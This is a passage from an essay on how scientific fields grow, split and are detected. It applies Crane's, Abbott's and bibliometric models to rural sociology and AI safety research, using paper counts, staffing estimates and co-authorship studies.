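Other models track opinions rather than membership. David's *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* treats invisible colleges as overlapping networks of personal contacts in which opinions about which claims and methods are valid circulate. David adds shocks from experiments to the voter model, in which people form their views by polling others. Such a model can help explain which paradigm a community adopts, but not how many people will work on it.

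### Hagstrom's objections

In a review of Crane's book, quoted at length in Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), Hagstrom called the theory "simple, too simple in fact". He wrote that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well as logistic curves did. If so, those graphs couldn't show that growth was logistic, the shape that contact between scientists was supposed to produce.

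Hagstrom also doubted that weak ties cause slow growth. An area may have few ties because it is very new or nearly finished, or because no discipline has given it a regular place. A one-time survey can't separate these possibilities from Crane's explanation. That would require following several young areas to see whether the ones with more ties later grew faster.

He also complained that Crane wrote almost nothing about what the researchers were thinking. Crane later confirmed that the early studies had concentrated much more on how scientists communicated than on what they communicated. This is a serious gap because the last stage of the theory depends on whether an area has run out of good problems. A mathematician could judge whether this had happened in the study of finite groups, but nobody could tell by counting the mathematician's contacts.

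The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar also argued that the growth may depend on how the analyst counts papers. Specialties have no natural boundary, so the analyst's choice of which papers to include affects the shape of the growth curve. Harvey adds that the argument can become circular. If we assume that fast growth requires an invisible college, we will infer one wherever we see fast growth.

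These objections do little to weaken Crane's survey, which is good evidence that researchers scattered across many universities formed a group with a few people at its centre. Her explanation of growth is much less certain.

### How an area of rural sociology declined

The research on farmers that Crane studied grew quickly and later faded, which makes it a useful test of her last stage. Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues, in *Diffusion Research Needs*, counted at least 400 American studies of how new farming practices spread, most of them recent at the time. Friedland (2010), in *Who Killed Rural Sociology?*, reproduces the share of articles in the journal *Rural Sociology* that were on this subject: 0.4 percent in 1936–1945, 4.7 percent in 1946–1955, and 7.0 percent in both 1956–1965 and 1966–1976.

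According to *Agricultural Innovation*, this kind of study peaked in the mid-1960s, and by the mid-1970s rural sociologists were beginning to question the whole tradition. Yet these figures formed an almost perfect logistic curve, and someone looking at them in 1976 might have expected the plateau to last.

Some critics objected that researchers usually relied on farmers' memories of what they had done years before, and mostly studied innovations that had succeeded. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) cites the economist Vernon Ruttan's view that interest in the theory declined as people came to see it as a source of inequality among farmers. Advisers who followed the theory concentrated on the most innovative farmers, who tended to be richer. When these farmers produced more, prices fell for everyone, including those who couldn't afford the new methods.

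Money also affected the rise and the decline. State agricultural experiment stations and the US Department of Agriculture paid for most of the studies because they wanted farmers to adopt new methods sooner. Friedland argues that these funders rewarded such work and discouraged research on subjects that might offend powerful farming interests. In the 1980s, falling farm incomes and heavy debts made it harder to believe that farmers mainly needed to adopt new methods faster.

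Crane's model explains part of this. She found that new ideas in the area had become less frequent before 1969, ahead of most of the criticism, which suggests that researchers were already running short of good problems. But the journal kept publishing as many articles on the subject for years afterwards, probably because the funding continued. The later decline was due in large part to politics and farm prices, which the model leaves out.

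Whether the area ended depends on where we draw its boundary. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the sociologist Everett Rogers counted publications on how innovations spread in any discipline, including marketing, education and geography. There were 146 by 1953, 647 more by 1963 and another 1,417 by 1973. Rogers thought the stage of demise did not seem to have begun. But the total by 1981 was 3,085. If that total covers the same kinds of publication, the pace had fallen from about 142 a year between 1963 and 1973 to about 109 a year after that. Rogers also saw a "bland sameness" in the newer studies, even though researchers in different disciplines were by then reading each other's work, which Crane would have expected to keep the ideas fresh.

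### AI safety's share of conference papers

AI safety is at a much earlier point on whatever curve it is following. Researchers in machine learning publish much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

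| Year | AI safety's share | AI safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Gilbert and Woolgar's objection applies here too. Leaving out the 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would reduce the total of 2,328 safety papers by 28 percent. The line between safety and the neighbouring classes is also unclear, and part of the rise may come from authors who have started to mention safety in their abstracts. But the count covers only conference papers, so it misses the workshop papers, preprints and blog posts where a lot of safety research appears. Only nine of the papers are on AI control, which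 studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers.

No single logistic curve fits the whole series for AI safety's share. On a logistic curve, the annual percentage growth can only fall, but the share hardly changed between 2020 and 2021 and then nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Something the equation leaves out must have changed, and the most obvious candidate is the spread of chatbots after late 2022.

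The last three years look more regular, with growth of 45 percent followed by 36 percent. We can fit a logistic curve to them by choosing a ceiling and finding the straight line that best fits ln(*p*/(*K* − *p*)), where *p* is AI safety's share and *K* is now the highest share it could reach. The table shows the results for three ceilings. The last is the mathematical limit, but it is absurd as a forecast because every accepted paper would have to be about safety.

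| Ceiling | 2024 (actual 4.2%) | 2025 (actual 6.1%) | 2026 (actual 8.3%) | Forecast for 2028 | Forecast for 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| 100% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 44.6% |

All three curves come within about 0.1 percentage points of every observation, which is less than the variation we would expect from chance. If each accepted paper in 2026 independently had an 8.3 percent probability of being about safety, the share would typically vary by about 0.25 percentage points.

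For 2028, the forecasts with ceilings of 15 and 20 percent are about one percentage point apart, and even the extreme ceiling adds less than three more points. But by 2032, the highest forecast is three times the lowest. The curves are similar now because a field far below its ceiling grows almost as if it had no ceiling.

Exactly one logistic curve passes through the three points, so the ceiling can be calculated instead of chosen. It is about 17 percent. But NeurIPS could easily move the share for 2026 by half a point in either direction. At 7.8 percent, the calculated ceiling would be about 10.5 percent, and at 8.8 percent it would be 131 percent, which is impossible. Early data like these can't reveal the ceiling, so the slower percentage growth since 2024 is no reason to think that AI safety is close to levelling off.

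### Counting people in AI safety

The number of papers doesn't show how many people work in a field, because one person may write several in a year and another none. A September 2025 count listed organizations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The total was about 600 for technical work and 500 for non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. A 2022 estimate was 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work.

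An exponential curve best fitted the technical total from 2010 to 2025, with growth of 21 percent a year, which doubles the total about every 3.6 years. A straight line fitted the non-technical total well, although growth in that total sped up around 2023.

The curve for technical staff may reflect when organizations were founded more than how they hired. The list gives each organization a founding year and a single staff figure. The count seems to apply that figure to every year since the organization's founding, so it would include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. That would make the early totals too high and the estimated growth too slow.

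A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that the count covered only people at organizations known for AI safety, so it missed many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. It listed 10 people at the center, where the researcher would have counted 18. The person who made the count agreed that many contributors were missing. Much of the recent growth in safety papers has come from researchers outside the dedicated organizations, so the undercount may be growing.

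Some of the figures are too high, however. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25 people, but one member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but nobody has measured either.

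Another reader thought the 2025 points made the technical curves look more like an S than an exponential. The reply was that the year was not over, so the list lacked organizations that had yet to begin. That can explain only part of the slowdown. The list has 15 technical organizations founded in 2024 and 5 founded in 2025, and at the 2025 pace the full year would have brought about 7. But new organizations are often small and hard to find in their first months, so the 2025 figure would probably have risen later. The curve also leaves out hiring by older organizations, so the field could have kept growing quickly even if people were founding fewer new ones.

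## Abbott's fractal distinctions and the splitting of disciplines

A growth curve treats a field as a single group, so it can't show whether the field is splitting into groups that no longer work together. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that the social sciences keep dividing along the same few lines. He hoped to end some tiresome arguments, such as the one between positivists, who think researchers can and should measure social life formally, and interpretivists, who think they can't and shouldn't. The two sides often misunderstood each other, because the same person could be a positivist to one colleague and an interpretivist to another.

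### A tree with the same fork at every level

A fractal is a shape that looks the same at every scale, as a fern's fronds look like small ferns and their leaflets like smaller ones. Abbott used "fractal distinction" for a contrast that divides a field and then divides each half again in the same way. In a later summary of the theory, *Después de Chaos. Auto similaridad en las ciencias sociales* (2016), his example was the contrast between quantitative and qualitative research.

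Social science can be drawn as a tree that splits into a quantitative and a qualitative branch, each of which splits again in the same way. On the quantitative branch, some researchers fit equations to estimate causes, such as the effect of schooling on income. Others use numbers mainly to describe, for instance by sorting people into clusters with similar answers, and they form the qualitative side of that branch. On the qualitative branch, some researchers index and code their material to look for patterns in the codes, while others interpret it closely without formal measurement.

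A person's label therefore depends on who they are compared with. Someone who sorts people into clusters is quantitative compared with an ethnographer, who studies people by living among them, but qualitative compared with someone who fits equations. A sociologist who says "I'm quantitative" tells us little unless we know who else is in the conversation.

Abbott thought it was a mistake to arrange the four groups in a line from most to least quantitative. Historians have traditionally told the story of particular events, while sociologists have looked for general causes. Some historians later took up causal methods, and some sociologists took up narrative. These historians ended up closer in method to quantitative social science than to most of history, and these sociologists ended up closer to history than to most of sociology, though they still called themselves historians and sociologists.

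These contrasts let two strangers quickly work out how their approaches are related, but they are also easy to manipulate. A researcher who wants an ally can point to an earlier fork where both took the same branch, and one who wants an enemy can dwell only on the last fork.

Several contrasts usually operate at once, and people's positions on them tend to go together. Positivists, for example, are often realists, who think that social facts exist independently of how people describe them. Six contrasts with two sides each allow 64 combinations, but if everyone's positions always went together, only two would exist. Abbott admired the sociologist John Mohr for breaking one of these associations. Mohr studied how nineteenth-century New Yorkers thought about poverty, which is normally a question for close reading. He instead had a computer measure how often charities mentioned two kinds of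 needy people in the same description.

### How a defeated side's ideas return

In a fractal division, side A separates from side B and then develops an A-like part and a B-like part of its own. Ordinary specialization divides fields without repeating an earlier contrast, as when biology divided into ecology, genetics and other subjects, and genetics produced molecular genetics.

If A defeats B, it still has to deal with whatever B used to explain. Some members of A take up B's subjects and form a new B-like group within A, though they still think of themselves as A. Members of a later generation may fight over the same contrast again.

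Abbott's example is the dispute between consensus and conflict theorists in American sociology. Consensus theorists thought that shared norms held society together, while conflict theorists explained social life by struggles between groups. During the dispute, the conflict theorists found it easy to reject the concept of institutions, which seemed to them to assume stability and agreement. After they won in the 1970s, they faced economists who regarded social order as merely the result of individual behaviour in markets. Compared with the economists, the conflict theorists were now the consensus side, and they had to defend the reality of lasting institutions as their old opponents had done.

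This explains how a word such as "institution" can change its meaning within a few decades, but it doesn't show that the victory caused the change. Economists were extending their methods to many social questions in those years, and sociologists might have defended institutions against them whichever side had won.

*Methods of Discovery* (Abbott, 2004) describes how the contrast between realists and constructionists in sociology also appeared within the study of crime. Constructionists think that people create social facts as they interact and describe what they are doing. The study of crime was for a long time one of the most realist parts of sociology, since few events seem more real than an arrest. In the 1950s, however, labelling theorists argued that people became criminals only if they broke the law and were then caught, charged, convicted and sentenced by the police and courts, and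 that many offenders escaped at each step. If poorer offenders escaped less often, official figures would show more crime among the poor even if everyone broke the law equally often.

The realists had a smaller version of the argument among themselves. Chicago's recorded crime rate rose 83 percent in 1962, and everyone knew that the reporting procedures had changed and the amount of crime had not. So some realists wanted to measure crime by surveying victims. They then had to decide whether a series of harassing acts was one crime or many, and whether a fixed list of answers would influence what victims reported. They still believed that crime was real and could be measured, but they argued about how far their own methods created the numbers.

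The case is good evidence that similar questions arise at two levels, but it is less clear that they are the same dispute, because anyone who measures anything has to decide what to count. An engineer, for example, can ask whether two faults in a machine are really one without being a constructionist.

Old ideas can also return because researchers forget them. Abbott describes a cycle that often lasts about one academic generation. A few people write unconventional work, and their successors turn it into a system and train students. The material that fits the new approach best soon runs out, much as Crane's rural sociologists produced fewer new ideas over time. Cautious recruits then apply the approach mechanically, while bolder ones try it on harder cases and add complications until it loses its clarity. Young researchers who want to make a name for themselves then take up the opposite position.

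Scholars may not realize that others have held their idea before, because the words have changed. In the 1960s, the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann wrote about "symbolic universes", an idea with roots in philosophy. Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault later wrote about "discourse", which owed more to literary theory. Abbott treats the second as a partial rediscovery of the first. The meanings differ somewhat, so deciding whether an old idea has returned or a new one resembles it takes judgement.

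Some groups never return to the centre but keep dividing at one extreme until only small sects remain. Abbott thinks this happened to academic Marxists and to sociologists of science. In the 1980s, sociologists of science competed over who thought more things were socially constructed, although other sociologists regarded all of them as constructionists.

Abbott expects fractal cycles mainly when resources are scarce. If money and posts are plentiful, a new group can set up its own subfield without defeating anyone. If universities stop growing, promotion becomes harder and young researchers have more reason to present their work as a break with the past.

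### Why disciplines survive

Abbott argued that American disciplines survive their frequent divisions because they rest on institutions that don't require their members to agree. This explanation is largely separate from his theory of fractal distinctions.

Brint and colleagues (2012), in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, follow Abbott in saying that disciplines organize both the national job market for professors and undergraduate majors, the subjects in which American students take their degrees. The job market gives people with doctorates from one sociology department a chance of a job in another. The major brings in students, which gives a university a reason to keep employing sociologists whatever is happening in their research.

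A department belongs both to a university and to a discipline. A university can close its sociology department with little loss to the discipline, but it can't easily do without departments altogether, because it has no other model for governing itself. Sociologists can therefore disagree about nearly everything and still have the same employers and teach the same degree. Disciplines also survive when subjects move between them. Economists, for example, have taken up topics from experimental social psychology, and much of psychology has become a kind of biology.

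Our confidence in this arrangement should depend partly on its age. Brint and colleagues credit late nineteenth-century university builders, such as Daniel Coit Gilman of Johns Hopkins and William Rainey Harper of Chicago, with encouraging its growth. Jacobs dates the dominance of disciplines in their present form only to the end of the Second World War. On that dating, their durability has been tested for about 80 years, and American universities were expanding for much of that time. Abbott noted in 2016 that the system was changing, because universities had begun to let student demand decide how many professors each subject got.

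A field with an undergraduate degree but no job market of its own must hire people trained in other disciplines. These professors may need to keep publishing in their old disciplines in case they have to look for another job, and their doctoral students will have few obvious places to apply. A field with a job market but no undergraduate degree can place its graduates while research money lasts, but it has no steady teaching income to protect its posts when grants fall.

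A field that lacks a support is more likely to become dependent on another discipline than to disappear, and it may last a long time that way, as German psychology did within philosophy. Abbott's argument also concerns universities, so it can't be used to predict how long companies or nonprofits will keep paying for a field such as AI alignment.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who worry about the harm AI could do have divided into two groups, AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the division in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They defined AI safety as technical work on making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and AI ethics as work on the social, moral and philosophical implications of AI, such as studies of how hiring software can perpetuate gender bias.

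Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. The 2,874 that matched only safety terms counted as safety papers, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics papers, and the other 609 were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers, and studied which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had written together.

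They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. To check whether this could be due to chance, they randomized the data in two ways, 1,000 times each. In one, they kept the network of co-authors but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but randomized whom the links led to. Both gave significantly lower percentages.

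Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be true of everyone they counted. When two people write a paper together, it counts toward both of their scores, so someone with only safety papers can't have written with someone who has only ethics papers. All the collaborations across the divide must involve authors with mixed records, who made up 51 percent of the network. The study seems to have assigned these authors to one side or the other.

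The same feature of the method exaggerates the divide. Suppose two researchers write a safety paper together, and each then writes two more papers with other people, choosing between safety and ethics by tossing a coin. If the method assigns each researcher to the side with most of their papers, the two will end up on the same side 62.5 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent, although neither prefers either subject. Neither null model corrects for this, because both break the connection between authors' labels and the papers they wrote together. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. The divide would probably still appear, since 83.1 percent is well above the 62.5 percent in this example, but its size is unknown.

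The evidence that a few people connect the two sides is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of bridging connections, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5 percent of authors with the most links lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. That figure was still 86.4 percent when the safety and ethics labels were randomized, and 77.0 percent when the links were randomized. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people who write with very many others, and it would appear between almost any two groups in the network.

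Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of at most five co-author steps. Such chains linked 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random, which supports the idea of a divide. But they linked only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6 percent within safety. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to have a short route to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The two sides look more like one fairly connected group and one scattered group than like two closed communities.

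### Does the split recur within safety?

Even a clean division between safety and ethics would be fractal only if the same contrast divided safety again. We first have to decide which contrast that is, because the two sides differ in several ways. Safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a problem of control and to worry about future systems, while ethics researchers tend to treat it as a problem of justice and to study present harm. Safety work is also more technical.

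There are hints of a second fork. Roytburg and Miller describe AI security as a related field that applies safety researchers' concerns to present-day systems, which resembles the contrast between present and future. The September 2025 count of AI safety staff separated technical work from governance and advocacy, much like the contrast between technical and social. But people can divide up work without disagreeing about it, as surgeons and anaesthetists do. Roytburg and Miller did not test whether safety researchers form separate groups, but someone could do so by removing the ethics papers from their data and looking for clusters of co-authors among the rest.

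Safety and ethics researchers also study some similar problems under different names. Ethics researchers study transparency and safety researchers study interpretability, but both want to know why a model produced a given output. Work on accountability in ethics also overlaps with work in safety on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems too complex to check directly. This resembles the renaming of ideas that Abbott describes. In his cycle, however, the winners take over the losers' subjects, and here neither side has yet defeated the other, so both may simply have noticed the same problems.

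Abbott's conditions give little reason to expect a fractal cycle in AI safety now. The field has been growing quickly, so people with a new approach can often start their own organization or research area without winning an argument first. His theory implies that quarrels repeating the split with AI ethics will become more likely if funding and jobs stop growing. Abbott also developed the theory for the social sciences, and thought natural scientists were better at fitting narrower theories into more general ones. AI ethics has strong roots in social science, but much of AI safety is closer to engineering, where an experiment can sometimes settle a dispute.

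### Finding a contrast afterwards

The main objection to Abbott's theory is that an analyst can always find a suitable contrast once a field has split. Abbott lists nine basic debates in the social sciences, including choice against constraint and individuals against groups. Suppose each has an independent 30 percent chance of seeming to fit a given split. The chance that at least one will seem to fit is then 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 percent, whereas an analyst who had to name the contrast in advance would be right only 30 percent of the time.

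The analyst can also choose where to put each group. Abbott placed the digital humanities, which use computers to study texts and culture, on the qualitative branch if their purpose was to help interpretation, and on the quantitative branch if it was to mechanize description. That distinction may be sensible, but two people could use it to place the same project on opposite branches.

Abbott partly avoids the objection by recommending the contrasts as a way to find new questions. For example, researchers on stress found only weak correlations between stressful events and unhappiness, so they began to study how people cope. They later asked when heavy drinking stops being a way of coping and becomes a symptom, which is an interpretive question in a very positivist field. The contrasts only have to be useful for finding questions, but a theory of why fields split must also rule something out.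 Abbott also warned against taking the contrasts as the one true nature of things.

Some of the theory's broader predictions are hard to refute. *The Variety of Sociological Explaining and the (In-)Evitability of Eclecticism*, a German article that builds on Abbott, concludes that all attempts to unify sociology's point of view must ultimately fail. This prediction has no deadline, so even a unification that had lasted fifty years would not contradict it.

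A fair test would fix the contrast and the time limit in advance. For AI safety, a researcher could start today by choosing the contrast between technical and social approaches and writing rules for classifying papers by it. Five years later, people who did not know the theory would use these rules to classify new safety papers, while someone else identified groups of co-authors without seeing the classifications. The prediction would fail if the groups matched the contrast no better than chance, for instance because people had divided by employer or by the kind of model they studied. It would also fail if safety researchers had not divided into separate groups, although a defender of Abbott could fairly reply that money had remained plentiful.

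To test the claim about scarcity, researchers would need to compare fields. They could take twenty that were growing and twenty that were not, and count how often each repeated an earlier split over the following decades. If the growing fields repeated splits as often as the others, Abbott would be wrong about when fractal cycles happen. To test the rest of the cycle, researchers would need to track the subjects the losing side studied after each dispute. If the winners usually abandoned those subjects, the theory would no longer explain why old ideas come back.

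## Detecting new specialties with citation and collaboration data

Testing Abbott's theory on AI safety would require finding the field's groups without first deciding where the divisions lie. Bibliometricians have worked on this problem since the 1960s. They look for specialties by analyzing citations, word use, and co-authorship.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Papers 1, 2 and 4 are about human memory, and papers 3, 5 and 6 are about computer memory. A, B, C and D are older works.

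| New paper | Authors | Older works cited | Main word in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | A, B | memory |
| 2 | Cal, Dee | A, B | memory |
| 3 | Ed, Fay | C, D | memory |
| 4 | Ben, Cal | A, B, C | recall |
| 5 | Dee, Ed | C, D | storage |
| 6 | Ana, Fay | C, D | storage |

### Co-citation clustering

In *Co-citation in the scientific literature*, Henry Small (1973) proposed linking two works by the number of later papers that cite both. In the example, three papers cite A and B together, and three cite C and D together. Only paper 4 cites A or B along with C. If we link works that at least two papers cite together, we get two clusters, A–B and C–D. If we require only one paper, paper 4 joins all four works into a single cluster.

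Small and Belver Griffith tried this on the natural sciences in 1974. *Mapping the Structure of Science* describes their procedure. They took 93,800 papers from the first quarter of 1972 and selected the 1,832 works that these papers cited at least ten times. They counted how often each pair of works appeared in the same reference list, dropped the pairs below a threshold, and put two works in the same cluster if a chain of the remaining pairs connected them.

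With a threshold of three, Small and Griffith found 44 clusters of three or more works. A threshold of six gave 47, and a threshold of ten gave 18. Most clusters had a recognizable subject, such as plate tectonics. But at the lowest threshold, one biomedical cluster contained 801 of the 1,310 works that had any link. Papers on laboratory methods, such as a widely used way to measure protein, linked these works because biologists with little else in common used the same techniques. When Small and Griffith removed 29 methods papers and raised the threshold to four, the rest split into 74 clusters.

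The method is only partly objective. *Mapping the Structure of Science* counts objectivity among the method's advantages because a computer decides which works belong together, but people chose the thresholds, noticed that the biomedical cluster looked wrong, and worked out which papers to remove.

Co-citation is also slow, because a paper can't join a cluster until others have cited it often enough. In *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, Garfield, Malin and Small (1978) wrote that important papers normally take two or three years to become highly cited. In the typical cluster they described, one to three discovery papers appear together, and a burst of papers working out the new ideas joins them a year later. The cluster becomes more stable in the third or fourth year, then declines or changes direction.

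Their best example was research on collagen, the main protein of connective tissue. In 1971 researchers reported a precursor of collagen, now called procollagen. Papers about it entered the collagen cluster in 1972, and by 1973 the cluster shared no works with the 1970 cluster. Garfield and colleagues then asked collagen researchers, without showing them the clusters, which papers had first described the most important recent advances. Of the nine papers they named, five were in the cluster and two others were too recent to be included.

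This is good evidence that co-citation can find a real change in research, but the change was within an existing specialty. In a sample of 31 clusters, only about 55 percent of the works remained from one year to the next, and scientists don't change specialty nearly that often. So a new cluster may consist of papers that the same scientists have begun to cite.

### Bibliographic coupling

M. M. Kessler's older method, bibliographic coupling, links new papers by the references they share. Any two of papers 1, 2 and 4 share two references, as do any two of papers 3, 5 and 6. Paper 4 shares only one reference with each paper in the second group. If we link only papers that share at least two references, we get the two groups we would want.

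Garfield and colleagues called the two methods mirror images and expected them to produce the same clusters. They do in this example, but coupling has an advantage for finding new specialties. A paper has its references from the day it appears, so coupling can assign it to a cluster before anyone has cited it.

However, the founders of a new specialty often come from different fields and cite different works. If a psychologist and an engineer separately begin to study how people use phones to remember things, their first papers may share no references. Coupling would then group each paper with others from its author's old field.

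### Bursts of words

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed a method for finding words that suddenly become more common. It models each word as having an ordinary rate of use and a higher burst rate, and finds the sequence of ordinary and burst years that best explains the counts. Each start of a burst carries a penalty, so that not every small rise counts as a burst.

Suppose that a phrase appears in 2 of 100 papers in each of three years, then in 10 and then in 9. Its average rate, *p*, is 5 percent, and we set the burst rate at twice that. The evidence for a burst in a year when *r* of *n* papers use the phrase is

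*r* ln 2 + (*n* − *r*) ln((1 − 2*p*)/(1 − *p*))

The score is about −3.9 in each of the first three years, 2.1 in the fourth and 1.3 in the fifth. A common penalty is the logarithm of the number of years, here 1.6. The last two years together score 3.4, which exceeds the penalty, so the method reports a burst that begins in the fourth year. If we tripled the penalty to 4.8, the method would report no burst.

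A burst in the use of a term can appear before citations accumulate, but only if people have agreed on the term. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, pointed out that researchers in a new area often lack settled jargon and use terms from older areas. They also warned that many bursts are due to hype.

### Clusters of similar text

Other methods group papers by all the words in their titles or abstracts. In the example, matching only the main title words would group papers 1, 2 and 3, although paper 3 is about computers, and would leave paper 4 on its own. One reason Garfield and colleagues gave for preferring citations is that words like "plasma" and "complex" mean different things in different sciences.

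Newer methods partly solve this problem by using a language model to turn each abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Abstracts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a computer groups the papers whose lists are closest. This would probably put paper 4 with the other papers on human memory, because its abstract would mention people and forgetting.

Text clustering can include a paper as soon as it appears, as well as blog posts that have no formal references. But it shows only that people write about similar things, not who works with whom. For example, it might put AI safety and AI ethics papers together, although researchers in the two groups mostly don't write papers with each other.

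### When scattered groups join up

Co-authorship is more direct evidence of a community. After the first three papers in the example, the six authors form three separate pairs. Papers 4 and 5 connect the pairs in a chain, with five steps between Ana and Fay. Paper 6 turns the chain into a ring, so nobody is more than three steps from anyone else. The authors are now one connected group, although the citations still show two subjects.

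Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, argued that successful fields go through a similar change. They used keyword and citation searches to build databases of eight fields, had experts check them, and linked any two authors who had ever written a paper together in the field. As a field grew, the number of links followed

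links = *A* × (authors)^*α*

where *A* and *α* are constants for each field. If *α* is 1, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If *α* is above 1, it rises. The table gives the figures from Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2008 report on the same eight fields. The last column, calculated from *α*, is the change in links per author each time the number of authors doubles.

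| Field | Years | Papers | Authors | *α* | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1981–2005 | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2005 | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
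| Scrapie and prions | 1960–2005 | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1984–2005 | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 1980–2005 | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

In the successful fields, the largest group of connected authors grew from a small part of the network to most of it. Physicists call this percolation, when separate clusters suddenly join into one that spans the system as links accumulate. The shortest route between the two most distant connected authors grew at first, then stayed at about 12 to 14 steps even as more people joined.

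Cold fusion never made the transition, despite hundreds of papers. Its researchers hoped to produce nuclear fusion near room temperature, but they never had an experiment that others could rely on. Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that a field forms when shared ideas and techniques let separate groups work together. Quantum computing fits this well, because its collaboration network did not become denser until researchers found a common framework in the mid-1990s.

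The 2008 report also suggests that postdocs make networks denser, because they move between laboratories every few years and write papers in each, connecting groups that would otherwise be separate. Biomedical postdocs stay about a third longer in each post than those in physics and astronomy, which might explain why biomedical networks became denser more slowly. If so, the exponents partly reflect young scientists' career patterns, and a field whose researchers rarely move could have shared ideas but a sparse network.

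Cold fusion is only one failed field, so it provides very little evidence about failure. Its exponent was also close to that of H5N1 influenza, a legitimate subject that governments urgently wanted people to study. These were the two smallest fields, so size may explain part of their similarity. Bettencourt and Kaiser thought the transition was probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient, because huge collections of patents and of physics papers also seem to go through it, even though they are not single fields.

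Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied nine fields, leaving out cold fusion, which their earlier study had included. The transition came at 18 authors in H5N1 research, 171 in quantum computing and 6,285 in sustainability science, so no single size marks the formation of a field. Their databases also changed a great deal between the two studies. The one for carbon nanotubes covered six more years but had 13,500 papers instead of 30,521. As Gilbert and Woolgar said of growth curves, the results depend heavily on which papers the analyst includes.

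In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) tried to avoid choosing fields by hand. They had a computer sort the vocabulary in the titles and abstracts of 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, into 50 topics. In 22 topics, the authors formed a large, densely connected group over time. In 17, they formed a large group with few links beyond those holding it together, and in 9 they formed no large group. The count omits the other two topics.

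Only 22 of the 50 networks made the transition, although Citron and Way concluded that a large majority do. Better data would raise the number, because ten experimental topics formed large groups only in a second database that covered them more fully. But both databases kept every link forever. When Citron and Way removed links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, large groups often formed much more slowly or not at all. Two people who wrote one paper together in 1995 may not be colleagues in 2015, so some of these groups were probably not real communities.

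### Do clusters match groups of people?

In 1977, Mullins and colleagues compared co-citation clusters with the ties between the scientists involved and found that the two were associated. A year later, Garfield and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how closely clusters of papers corresponded to social networks. According to *The cognitive structure of cocitation clusters associated with scientific specialties* (1986), the specialties that Mullins's team covered in its 1977 and 1980 studies included research on Australia antigen, a sign of hepatitis B infection, and on L-dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease.

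Australia antigen was a favourable case because its cluster was tightly linked. In Small and Griffith's data, two thirds of the possible pairs among its 15 works were linked, compared with 7 percent in nuclear physics. We can't assume that researchers in looser clusters know each other as well. A check that starts from clusters also can't find communities that the method missed.

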